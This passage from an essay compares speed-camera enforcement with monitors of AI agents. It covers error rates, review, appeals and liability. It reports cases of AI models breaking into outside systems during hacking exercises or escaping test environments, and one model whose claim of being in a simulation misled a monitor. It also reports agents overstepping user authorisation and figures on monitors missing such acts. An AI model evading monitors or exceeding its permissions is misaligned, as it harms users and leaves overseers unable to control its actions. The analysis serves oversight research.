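| Internal research model | Would have blocked 7% of actions | Would have flagged the incident |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to judge the attack permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the same monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The internal model's actions looked like an ordinary exercise, but its reasoning identified the harm it had caused. Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed that incident without that reasoning.

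A company that used both kinds of monitor would have had a good chance of catching all three incidents. Two monitors that both read the reasoning could easily have missed the Mythos 5 incident. But if staff investigate whatever either monitor flags, they have to deal with the false positives of both.

### What went wrong with real cameras

Throughout 2012, Baltimore officials said that the city's 83 speed cameras had an error rate below 0.25%. The consultancy URS then examined a sample of that year's tickets from 37 of the cameras and found that more than 10% were wrong and another 26% were questionable (Broadwater and Calvert, 2014, *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates*, Baltimore Sun). Twelve cameras had made no errors, while one on Loch Raven Boulevard was wrong 58% of the time.

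The city issued about 700,000 tickets at $40 each in the 2012 financial year, so a 10% error rate would mean 70,000 wrong tickets, worth $2.8 million. This estimate is rough because the audit gave quiet cameras as much weight as busy ones. *Maryland*, an article on the motoring site TheNewspaper.com, reports that the auditors checked 933 tickets, taking the first 26 that each camera issued after a certain date. The Baltimore Mayor's Office's *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014) called the audit inconclusive.

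The auditors' 10% is a share of tickets, so it doesn't directly measure the false positive rate. If 5,000 cars pass a camera in a day and it produces 26 tickets, three of them wrong, its false positive rate is 0.06% but 11.5% of its tickets are wrong. Anyone who publishes an error rate for a camera or a monitor should state the denominator.

The auditors could find errors by comparing the speed on each ticket with the distance the car had moved between the ticket's two photographs, which were taken half a second apart. In that time, a car travels about 15 feet at 20 mph, roughly its own length, and twice as far at 40 mph. This check was largely independent of the radar, because a stray echo that changes the radar reading doesn't affect the photographs.

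Some of the errors had physical causes. In a letter quoted in Reason's *Manufacturer*, Xerox, which ran the cameras, blamed "radar effects" from reflection, refraction and absorption. The city's solicitor told the ABA Journal that large passing vehicles can distort a reading and that the cameras occasionally need recalibrating. The auditors found other errors that had nothing to do with measuring speed: pictures with several vehicles, tickets that went to the wrong vehicle, and misplaced cameras.

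In New York, the main problem was configuration. Cameras on the city's buses photograph vehicles that block bus lanes, and in 2024 they led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets. Rose (2025), in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*, reports that about 3,000 of these were issued during what should have been a 60-day warning period. In those cases the cameras had presumably detected real violations, but the drivers should not have been charged. According to Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions*, more than 870 tickets went to legally parked vehicles, which makes them false positives in the strict sense.

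The transit authority blamed a programming error by its supplier, Hayden AI. The company replied that the configuration was at fault, not the AI, but the distinction hardly matters to someone with a ticket. A configuration error also repeats itself. One Manhattan resident who had parked legally received about a dozen tickets, three of them in a single day. Fines in the programme now rise from $50 to $250 for repeat violations, according to the MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, June 12* (2026), so a fault like this could cost the driver more each time.

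Phone-detection cameras can misclassify what a driver is doing even when the picture is accurate. In 2023, the Dutch authorities fined Tim Hanssen €380 for using a phone on the A2 motorway when he was scratching his head, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 860*. In July 2025, a camera misidentified an ice pack as a phone when a woman driving home from the dentist in 's-Hertogenbosch held it to her cheek, according to PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025).

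### Tolerance and calibration

The margin between the speed limit and a camera's enforcement threshold, known as a tolerance, protects drivers from measurement errors. In New York, it is 10 mph.

A small tolerance can prevent nearly all false positives caused by small measurement errors. Suppose a device's readings vary around the true speed with a standard deviation of 1 km/h. A driver doing exactly 50 km/h in a 50 zone gets a reading above 50 half the time, above 53 about once in 740 passes, and above 55 about once in 3.5 million. But a device that flags only readings above 55 will usually miss drivers who really are doing 53 or 54.

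Tolerance works because small errors in the reading are much more likely than large ones. It doesn't help when the camera records the wrong car or the software misclassifies a legal parking space as a bus lane.

A tolerance offers less protection if nobody calibrates the device. New York's contractor inspects the calibration of its speed cameras once a year. If a device in the example consistently reads 4 km/h too high, a driver doing 50 km/h will get a reading above 55 about one time in six.

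### What could replace them for a monitor that judges intent

A speed camera's tolerance can be set in miles per hour, but there is no obvious unit for how far an agent has exceeded what its user authorised. The nearest equivalent may be a probability score. A developer can have the monitor estimate how likely it is that a run contains a violation, and ignore any run that scores below 90%. Because a model's stated confidence isn't a measured rate, the developer has to check whether people confirm violations in about nine in ten of the runs that score 90%, and adjust the scores if they confirm only three in ten.

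Tolerance could also depend on the possible damage. A company might ignore small oversteps that are easy to undo, such as an unrequested edit to a backed-up file, but flag every unrequested deletion of shared data. This works only if the monitor can estimate how much damage an action could do, which is often easier than working out what the user meant.

Giving the agent the benefit of the doubt about permission would be riskier. Anthropic's auto mode instead treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to clean up branches, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch. Even so, most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about permission. The monitor correctly classified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as consent. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a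 proposed code change but had not mentioned overwriting the project's history.

To calibrate this kind of monitor, a developer needs cases with known answers. Several people could judge the same runs separately, and the developer could test the monitor on the runs where they agree. The runs where they disagree are also useful because they show where the rule is unclear. If careful reviewers agree on only 85% of cases, a claim that the monitor is 95% accurate doesn't mean much.

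Users usually know best what they meant. Anthropic's test set of 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Testing a monitor on such cases is probably the closest a developer can get to testing a radar unit by driving past it at a known speed, although users may judge an action more harshly if it turned out badly. These cases are also hard to collect. The monitor missed 17% of the 52, but with so few cases, its true miss rate for actions like these could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

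A monitor also needs calibrating more often than a camera, because a car's speed means the same thing every year while developers keep changing the agents, the monitor and the tasks. Queensland's transport department checks every week that its software's results match human assessments, which seems a better model for AI companies than a yearly inspection.

### Error rates depend on the test

Auto mode has an unusually large number of published test results. The table shows how its miss rate varies from test to test.

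| Test | Share of violations missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company | 5.7% |
| Invented attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had improved the monitor | 7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 142 unauthorised actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

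The result for ambiguous tasks comes from an outside study summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, and the others come from Anthropic. The monitor does best on invented attacks, where the agent's action is plainly hostile. It does much worse when an honest agent misjudges how far its permission extends. OpenAI's experience suggests that such misjudgments are more typical of real work, so a low miss rate on invented attacks may not predict everyday performance well.

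Apollo's test shows how a developer can avoid tuning a monitor to the attacks used to test it. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld others. The improved monitor caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

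In the study of ambiguous tasks, the monitor also blocked 19.8% of the authorised actions, compared with 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's own traffic. Yet 27 of its 49 blocks were correct, a precision of 55%, because more than half of the actions in the study were unauthorised. If only 10 actions in 100,000 were overeager, a monitor with Anthropic's much lower error rates would have a precision of about 2%.

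When violations are rare, the number of blocks in ordinary use is hard to interpret. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful, but mistakes alone could account for the figure. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of only 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of a mistaken block. Someone would have to review a sample of the blocks to find out how many were correct.

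### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic ran a large search for very rare violations when it looked for break-ins like those in the hacking exercises. In the initial search, an AI agent reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents this way and disclosed them in July 2026.

The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident from January. Improving the search agent's judgment of individual transcripts would not have helped, because the agent never judged these ones. Measuring only the search's error rates would not have revealed the problem.

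Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from model training and from exercises unrelated to hacking. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity. The company published the results on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

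The four incidents involved seven runs, so about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts that Claude reviewed contained a break-in of this severity. When violations are this rare, even an excellent reviewer's flags are mostly false. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had about 9,200 false flags to read. To leave them only 100, Claude could have wrongly flagged no more than one transcript in 92,000.

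The scan made the search practical by looking for something simple. A web address is either in a transcript or not, so this step resembles a camera's measurement more than a judgment about intent. It also suited the purpose, since a model can't break into an outside system without connecting to it. But the scan could easily have filtered out a violation that left no sign of internet access, such as deleting a colleague's files.

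Finding the four known incidents again is encouraging but not very strong evidence that the search catches most incidents. A search that catches only half of them would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. The result makes it unlikely that the records contain dozens of similar break-ins, but it doesn't rule out one or two more, and it doesn't show how many less serious incidents there were.

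### Tired reviewers

Camera programmes rely on human reviewers to remove false positives, but a reviewer with too many cases may stop checking them properly. In 2012, a Baltimore driver received a speeding ticket for a car that was standing at a red light. The police required an officer to review each ticket, but said one officer could review up to 1,200 a day (Vermont Public, 2012). Over an eight-hour shift without a break, that allows 24 seconds per ticket. A later city council investigation found that the programme had been understaffed, according to The Real News Network.

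All of New York's traffic cameras together record more than 40,000 violations a day, and the city says that a person reviews every one. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 48 people working seven hours a day. Jalopnik's *New York City's $83 Million AI Bus Cameras* reports that the city declined to say how many reviewers it has, or how they failed to catch hundreds of tickets for legally parked cars.

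Anthropic's experiment with paid testers found that people who approve an AI agent's actions also become less careful as requests accumulate. But they still review some things carefully. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan is probably easier to understand than a command, and users see far fewer plans. Low precision makes attention harder to sustain, because after 100 false alarms a reviewer has little reason to expect the next alert to be different.

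When false positives are common, reviewers can dismiss correct flags too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for flawed training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

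Flaws of this kind weren't rare. When Anthropic stopped changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems and reinstated those only once they were fixed. If one environment in ten is flawed, and a monitor catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others, about two-thirds of its flags will be right. With the same error rates, most flags for a very rare violation would be false. Reviewers need to know how often such flags have been right to judge how much to trust one.

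Companies should also check the cases that reviewers reject. In New York, a contractor first reviews the speed-camera pictures, and the city reviews only those that the contractor accepts. The contractor rejected 36.6% of all speeding events in 2022. Auditors checked 195 rejections and found that 12 were wrong and another 11 lacked the records to justify them, according to the New York City Comptroller. The contractor had mistaken a postal vehicle for an emergency vehicle, and a vehicle was present in 4 of 10 cases that it had marked as having none.

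If 6% of all rejections were wrong, the contractor discarded about 25,000 valid cases in six weeks. The city couldn't have noticed, because it had no access to the rejected pictures and the contractor deleted them after 45 days. An AI company that reviews only confirmed flags would know little about the violations its reviewers dismissed. It could have a different person read a random sample of dismissed flags, and mix known violations into the queue to see whether reviewers recognise them.

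Reviewers also need enough information to tell when the software is wrong. In Las Vegas, parking officers may have to inspect the scene and take more pictures, because the software can't account for things like temporary signs. They can then issue the ticket, change it to a warning or dismiss it, Route Fifty reports. The equivalent for an AI monitor would be to let reviewers ask the user what they had authorised, since rereading the trajectory won't reveal a permission that isn't recorded in it.

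### Choosing the threshold

A monitor's threshold is the level of suspicion at which it flags a run. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more runs that contain none. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many false flags to accept to avoid one missed violation.

If a false flag costs *C* and a missed violation costs *M*, flagging a run is worthwhile when the probability that it contains a violation is greater than

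*C* / (*C* + *M*)

Suppose reviewing a flag costs $20 of a person's time and catching a violation saves $10,000. Any run with more than a 0.2% chance of containing a violation is then worth reviewing, so even a monitor with a precision of 0.9% can pay for itself. Reviewing all 10,090 flags in the worked example costs about $202,000, or $2,200 for each violation found. This calculation assumes the reviewers still recognise the 90 real violations after reading thousands of false positives.

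Blocking usually needs a higher threshold than review because it can stop legitimate work. If a mistaken block costs $200, the probability of a violation has to reach about 2% before blocking is worthwhile. Accusing an employee of misconduct should require much stronger evidence than either. A company that uses one monitor for all three purposes should set a separate threshold for each.

Traffic authorities can tolerate missing many violations. A New York driver who regularly goes 8 mph over the limit never gets a camera ticket, but faster drivers will probably pass the camera again, and most single instances of speeding do no harm. A single missed action by an AI agent may permanently destroy data. This is a reason to accept more false positives from monitors than from cameras, at least where a flag leads only to a review or a short delay.

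If a monitor flags too much, people may stop using it. During cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic doesn't run auto mode or its hacking classifiers, because legitimate work there looks like an attack and they flag so many actions. The hacking classifiers would have stopped the three incidents that Anthropic replayed, but only because they reacted to the opening instructions and would have stopped the exercises before the models had done anything wrong.

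No threshold would have solved this, because the classifiers were designed to detect hacking, which was the agent's assigned task. Anthropic has since built a narrower monitor that blocks an agent if it tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then ends the task and alerts a person. In the company's tests, the monitor reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, though it was built in response to them. It should also raise fewer false alarms, since an agent can attack its assigned target without trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet.

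## Notice, evidence, appeal and liability

A false flag from a camera or monitor does much less damage if someone can get it corrected. To contest a flag, the person flagged must hear of it in time to respond, see the evidence, reach a reviewer who can overturn the decision, and know who is answerable for it. Meeting three of these requirements may not be enough. For example, clear photographs and a fair hearing are of little use to a driver whose notice arrives after the appeal deadline.

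### Tickets that arrive late

A driver can incur several camera tickets before the first one arrives. In June 2022, two Toronto drivers each got ten tickets on one street within four weeks, according to Daily Hive's *A Toronto driver got 10 speeding tickets on the same road*.

In July 2025, Toronto's council considered a cap on the tickets an owner could receive from one camera before the first letter arrived. The City of Toronto's *Feasibility of Limiting the Number of Automated Speed Enforcement Infractions* (2025) reports that about 5,800 of the 94,243 tickets (6%) from the first month with all 150 cameras went to repeat offenders. That may overstate the problem, because some of those owners may already have received their first letter. Staff estimated that a cap would cost about $30,000 to set up and $520,000 in lost fines each time the city moved its mobile cameras.

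Staff opposed the cap, partly because it would delay the feedback that prompts drivers to slow down. This argument is weak because a driver learns nothing from a ticket that hasn't arrived. The city solicitor raised a stronger objection, that a cap might in effect exempt some drivers from provincial speeding laws at that spot, which a city has no power to do. According to CP24's *Notify the people faster* (2025), Mayor Olivia Chow wanted faster notices instead. These would have dealt with the cause. The City of Toronto's *Supplementary Report* (2026) explains that the council put off the decision until February 2026, and by then Ontario had banned the cameras, so the question was moot.

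Ontario cities had to issue a speed camera ticket within 23 days of the offence or drop it. Mississauga dropped 4,087 tickets because of a postal strike, according to INsauga's *Thousands of speed camera tickets scrapped in Mississauga, Ontario*. But someone who speeds past a camera every weekday could still commit about 16 more offences before the 23 days are up.

Notices can also fail to reach drivers. A reader told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution about getting into trouble for not paying a ticket on time after a camera company sent it to the wrong address. In Chicago, a judge allowed a suit by drivers who alleged that the city had found them liable without sending a required second notice, according to ABA Journal's *Judge allows suit alleging Chicago botched red-light camera notices*.

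An AI monitor can send a notice within seconds, but the notice may not reach the person who needs it. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says that warnings to customers who connect their own software to its models depend on violation thresholds across the customer's whole account. A firm may therefore hear nothing about its first few flagged requests, like a driver whose first ticket has not yet arrived.

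### Photographs and calibration records

Chicago's notices show three images of the vehicle, including a close-up of its number plate, according to the City of Chicago's *Red Light Camera Violation Defenses*. Toronto published certificates of accuracy for its cameras, and the City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement* links to them. An owner who has both the images and a certificate can check whether the authority has the right car and whether someone had tested the camera. Two timed photographs can also provide a check on the recorded speed, as they did for Baltimore's auditors.

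The Texas A&M Transportation Institute recommends that evidence of a violation be encrypted, read-only and invalid if anyone alters it. The same should apply to an AI agent's trajectory. Some agents can edit files on the machine they work on, so a company should store the trajectory where the agent can't write to it.

Courts have accepted photographs fairly readily. In *Idris v. City of Chicago* (Easterbrook, 2009), a federal appeals court held that photographs are at least as reliable as live testimony and that a city may decide camera-ticket cases on paper records. Nick Johns of the National Taxpayers Union argues in The Hill's *How red-light camera laws could help drive federal AI regulation* that people should be able to cross-examine whoever maintains the system, especially if it uses machine learning that nobody can properly inspect.

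Both arguments apply to an AI monitor, but to different parts of its output. The trajectory is like the photograph, because it shows what the agent did. The monitor's verdict that the act was unauthorised is a judgment, and the person affected by the verdict needs the reason for it as well as the trajectory.

A speed camera's calibration certificate is harder to replicate for an AI monitor. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, made far more mistaken blocks on ambiguous tasks than in Anthropic's own traffic, so the error rate from that traffic would mislead someone whose agent was blocked on an ambiguous task. A useful certificate would give the error rate of the same version of the monitor on similar work.

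### Reviewers and private vendors

In Toronto, a vehicle owner had 30 days to request a review by a screening officer, according to the City of Toronto's *About Automated Speed Enforcement Penalties*. The system also had hearing officers, and city policy protected both groups from political interference. In Georgia, drivers have struggled to find anyone with the power to help. They told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the city sent them to the state, the state sent them to the camera company, and the company sent them back again. One driver asked a state lawmaker for help and was told to get a lawyer.

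The quality of the appeal review can be challenged in court. In November 2026, a Florida judge refused to dismiss a driver's lawsuit over how Hillsborough County handles appeals against school bus camera tickets (LaGrone, 2026, *Judge allows Hillsborough school bus camera lawsuit to proceed*). The driver is seeking class-action status.

In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), the Florida District Court of Appeal ruled that the city had unlawfully handed police power to a private vendor, because the vendor had unfettered discretion over which images to send to an officer. The officer authorised a ticket by clicking "Accept".

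The Florida Supreme Court approved a similar programme four years later, in *Jimenez v. State* (2018). Aventura's vendor sent the police about 5,000 images a month and set aside another 3,000. But it followed the city's written guidelines, recorded a reason for each image it set aside, and sent any doubtful case to an officer. The court held that a vendor may review images for any purpose except deciding whether there is probable cause for a ticket. Officers approved only 65% to 70% of the images they received, which the lower appeal court took as a sign that they were not simply approving whatever the vendor sent.

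These rulings interpret a Florida law about traffic cameras, so they don't bind AI companies. Their reasoning is still a useful guide to dividing work between a monitor and people. A monitor that sorts trajectories for staff to investigate resembles Aventura's vendor, provided that it has written criteria and sends doubtful cases to staff. A monitor that blocks an action makes the kind of decision that the court reserved for an officer. The need to act quickly may justify automatic blocking, but prompt review by a person afterwards then becomes more important.

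### Fining the owner

Chicago fined a car's owner $90 when the car ran a red light, no matter who was driving. Owners could defend themselves by showing that the car had been stolen or sold, or that the signal was obscured, but not by naming another driver. Several owners sued and lost in *Idris*.

Easterbrook reasoned that a camera reliably shows which car ran the light but often not who was driving. If owners could escape the fine by blaming a friend or a child, the city could almost never prove them wrong. Fining owners also makes them more careful about lending their cars, and they can ask the driver to pay them back.

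Florida's red-light camera law lets owners avoid the fine by identifying the driver in an affidavit, according to News4JAX's *A South Florida judge ruled against a red-light camera ticket law* (2026). A Broward County judge ruled the law unconstitutional in March 2026. The judge called these cases "quasi-criminal", WFTV reported, so the state had to prove beyond reasonable doubt who was driving. Under the law, owners were instead presumed to have committed the violation unless they proved otherwise, according to Mid Bay News. The order decided only one case, and a higher court may disagree.

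The two rulings can be reconciled. Chicago held owners liable for a small civil fine because they owned the car, while Florida presumed that they had personally broken a traffic law, which is a more serious accusation and needs better proof.

When a vehicle's owner names the driver, the driver can be left with fewer options than the owner had. Fort Lauderdale sent a red-light notice to Dollar Rent A Car, which named June Dhar as the renter. By then Dhar could no longer pay the usual $158 and faced a more expensive traffic citation. The courts found that this violated Dhar's rights to due process and equal protection, Courthouse News reported. Anyone accused partway through a case needs a new notice and the same options as the person first accused.

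### Who answers for an agent

When a monitor flags an agent, the accused could be the user, the firm that deployed the agent, the developer or the model. The model's written reasoning may be useful evidence, but a person or firm has to be held responsible for what the model did.

The firm that deploys an agent is the closest match to a car's owner. Records usually show which firm's account ran the agent, even when it is unclear who was at fault. Easterbrook's reasons also largely apply. A firm that has to pay will be more careful about which agents it uses and what they can access, and it can try to recover the money from the developer.

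The comparison is weaker when the fault lies in the model. An owner can refuse to lend a car to a reckless friend, but a firm can't inspect how a developer trained its model, and the developer may replace the model next month. If one fault affects a thousand firms, fining them won't fix it, because only the developer can.

A firm could "name the driver" by using the trajectory to show that its instructions were clear and the agent ignored them. The trajectory is often better evidence than a photograph through a windscreen because it records the instructions as well as the act. But the developer may have the only complete copy, so a firm should keep its own records.

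Penalties on a whole account can also affect people who did nothing wrong. A company can lose access to Claude for its entire organisation, according to the blog post *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs and Billing Separately*. A speeding ticket, by contrast, doesn't stop the owner from using their other cars.

### What AI companies offer, and how often appeals succeed

Users whom Anthropic has banned from Claude can log in and fill out an appeal form. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can click a button to request a review, and anyone who receives a warning by mistake can send an email. Anthropic says replies are taking longer than normal.

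OpenAI lets users in the EU challenge certain moderation decisions through an internal complaint procedure, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The main point of contact for these users is an AI chat, though OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* also gives a phone number.

These procedures mostly cover accounts and content, and are poorly suited to a single action blocked mid-task. In that case, the quickest appeal is usually to the agent's user. For example, Claude Code stops after repeated blocks and asks the user what to do.

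The table's figures on Anthropic's bans and appeals come from the company's *Platform Security* (2025), its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026) and an earlier edition of that page. The blog post repeats the appeal figures from the earlier edition.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
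| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold and the success rate of appeals tripled. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban. The figures cover every kind of ban, including those for opening an account from an unsupported country, so they don't show how often a monitor misjudged an agent.

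Large online platforms reverse a much higher share of the decisions that users contest. In the EU, they overturned about 30% of 165 million contested decisions in two years (Pingen, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Maynard calculated from the platforms' own reports that the share was 39% in the second half of 2025, ranging from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online marketplace SHEIN (*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*).

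Users who lose an internal complaint can go to an independent body, but only about one did so for every 3,000 complaints. These bodies decided 7,770 cases in that half-year, and the platforms lost 85.5% of them. Maynard points out that the data can't show whether people take only their strongest cases that far or the platforms are too lenient when they review their own decisions.

### Why few appeals don't mean few errors

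Suppose a city sends out 100,000 tickets and 5,000 are wrong. Contesting a $90 fine takes time, so only 10% of the wrongly accused owners appeal, along with 1% of the others. The city gets 500 valid appeals and 950 invalid ones. If its reviewers decide every case correctly, it can truthfully report that owners appealed only 1.5% of tickets and that it overturned only 0.5%, even though 5% were wrong.

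In Toronto, misconfigured cameras produced 299 wrong tickets, which the city cancelled after a report from its vendor, according to the City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement cameras issue 7,645 tickets during first two weeks*. The errors came to light without appeals, and the vehicle owners didn't have to do anything.

The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's figures. The 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026 amount to 0.4% of all bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, about 1.2 million people or organisations would have lost an account by mistake. The true number is probably well below that, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and many banned accounts may belong to spammers who open another. Anthropic would have to review a random sample of unappealed bans to estimate the number, because appeals alone are not enough.

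Penalties for bad appeals make the numbers even harder to interpret. Platforms in the EU may suspend users who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints, and YouTube issued about 1.5 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025. These suspensions may reduce spam, but they may also discourage people with valid complaints.

### Rights under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people a right to human review when a computer alone makes a decision that has a legal or similarly serious effect on them. They can also ask for meaningful information about how the computer reached the decision.

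In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, clarified what that information has to include. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the company that produced the score had to describe its procedure well enough for the customer to understand which personal data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be more helpful.

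An earlier ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. If an employer disciplined someone largely because of an AI monitor's risk score, the rules on automated decisions might therefore apply even if a manager signed the disciplinary letter.

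The GDPR protects individuals, so a firm whose agent is blocked has no such rights under it, though an employee or customer might. It is also unclear whether losing an AI account is serious enough for those rights to apply.

The reversal figures above come from complaint procedures that the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms, but the Act covers AI companies only in part. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the Act covers only some features of Claude.ai. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine because of its search function. The designation will bring duties such as risk assessments and independent audits from January 2027, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). These duties don't give someone whose agent a monitor has stopped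 a right of appeal. There is also no obvious outside body to turn to. The six services listed in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) are all social media platforms.

The EU's AI Act adds protections for high-risk uses, which can include monitoring workers. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm VdA. In the United States, the due process rights in the camera cases limit governments, so they offer little protection against a private AI company.

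### A payment run that stops halfway

Suppose a firm's agent starts paying 200 suppliers at 2 a.m. It has paid 120 when it reaches a €48,000 transfer to a supplier with new bank details. A finance manager approved the new details last week, but the approval is in the accounting system and not in the agent's trajectory. The developer's monitor flags the large payment to an unfamiliar account as fraud and stops the run.

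An alert sent only to the employee who set up the run may go unread until 9 a.m., so a better system would also alert someone on call. The alert has to list the payments that went through, because an employee who restarts the run without knowing this could pay 120 suppliers twice.

The evidence should include the blocked transfer and the monitor's reason for blocking it, for example that the bank details had changed and the record contained no approval. The manager would then know what was missing. If the message said only "suspicious activity", the staff might look for a break-in instead.

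A second model that read the same trajectory would probably make the same mistake, so the reviewer needs the approval record from the accounting system. The finance manager could release the payment within minutes. But changed bank details are a common sign of fraud, and the manager may have been deceived, so it would be safer for a colleague to phone the supplier on a known number first. Meanwhile, the firm could let the other 79 payments go ahead, unless it had reason to think someone had taken control of the agent.

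The suppliers will charge the firm any late fees, much as a city fines a car's owner. The firm's contract with the developer determines whether it can recover the money, and may well exclude such losses. The GDPR gives the firm no right to an explanation, and an appeal form for banned accounts would not help. A firm that relies on an agent for payments should therefore agree in advance on how quickly someone will review a block, what evidence the firm will receive and who pays for a mistake.

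### Showing the evidence without revealing the criteria

The more a developer explains about a block, the more an attacker can learn about avoiding the next one. If the developer tells the firm that the transfer would have gone through with an approval in the record, a fraudster who reads the same explanation knows to forge an approval. An attacker could also use repeated appeals to test the monitor.

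Traffic law mostly avoids this conflict because the rule is public. A city can keep its enforcement threshold or the location of a hidden camera secret without weakening a driver's defence, since the case depends on the speed limit and the measured speed. Aventura's guidelines for its vendor became public in the *Jimenez* case, with little harm. One of them set the painted stop line as the boundary of the junction, and knowing this is little help to a driver who wants to run a red light.

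The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a company that wants to protect a trade secret to give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the affected person may see. National law can't set a general rule that withholds such information. AI companies could voluntarily do something similar by letting an independent reviewer examine the monitor's full instructions in a disputed case. The review would be too slow to get a payment run out on time, but it could settle who should pay for the delay.

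Developers can also choose criteria that are safe to publish. For example, a developer can tell everyone that a monitor accepts only approvals the finance manager enters through a separate login that the agent can't use. The criteria would have to stay secret if the monitor accepted any text that looked like an approval.

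## Legitimacy and the loss of public consent

Enforcement is legitimate when the people subject to it accept that the enforcer has the right to do it and does it fairly. A driver can resent a ticket and still see the enforcement as legitimate.

A programme can be effective and lawful without being legitimate. Toronto's speed cameras slowed traffic, and provincial law permitted them, but Ontario abolished them less than six years after they started. A better appeals process would probably not have saved them, because a driver with an accurate ticket could still object to the programme.

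### How Ontario lost its cameras

Toronto started with 50 speed cameras in January 2020 and had 150 by early 2025. The City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Update* (October 2025) made the case for keeping them. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children and Toronto Metropolitan University had found that the share of vehicles over the limit fell by 45% while a camera was in place, and the share at least 20 km/h over fell by 87%. In a survey by the Canadian Automobile Association, a motorists' organisation, 73% of respondents in Ontario supported cameras in targeted zones.

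Opponents called the cameras a "tax grab", and one on Parkside Drive attracted particular anger. The city installed it in April 2022, six months after a five-car crash there killed two people. It issued more than 70,000 tickets, worth over $7.5 million, and once recorded a car at 154 km/h in a 40 km/h zone. According to *'Predictable': Data shows speeding on Parkside Dr. up over 200 per cent*, vandals cut it down seven times between November 2024 and September 2025, and once dragged it through a park and dumped it in a pond. The city tried a thicker pole and then a surveillance camera, but neither stopped the vandals.

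By the seventh attack, people had cut down pole-mounted cameras 29 times across Toronto. Vandals later cut down 17 in two days. A few people could have done all this, so the damage shows how strongly some people felt but not how many agreed with them.

Premier Doug Ford began campaigning seriously against the cameras after the 17 came down. He argued that they did not slow drivers and that speed bumps, roundabouts and large flashing signs would. The hospital's study contradicted the first claim. The second was more reasonable, since speed bumps do slow traffic, but city staff later estimated that traffic calming in Toronto's school zones would take 13 years and cost $52 million, or about $4 million a year. That is twice what the city expected to spend on speed humps and similar measures in 2025.

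In October the city offered to put up larger signs, stop a camera from ticketing the same owner again within seven days, and run the cameras only from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays. City staff wrote that the changes were meant to "maintain and enhance public trust". They were due to start in mid-November, but only if the province still allowed cameras, and the province's law ended camera enforcement on 14 November. Global News' *Speeding increases in Toronto significantly after province turns off cameras* describes this as a "controversial and rapid removal".

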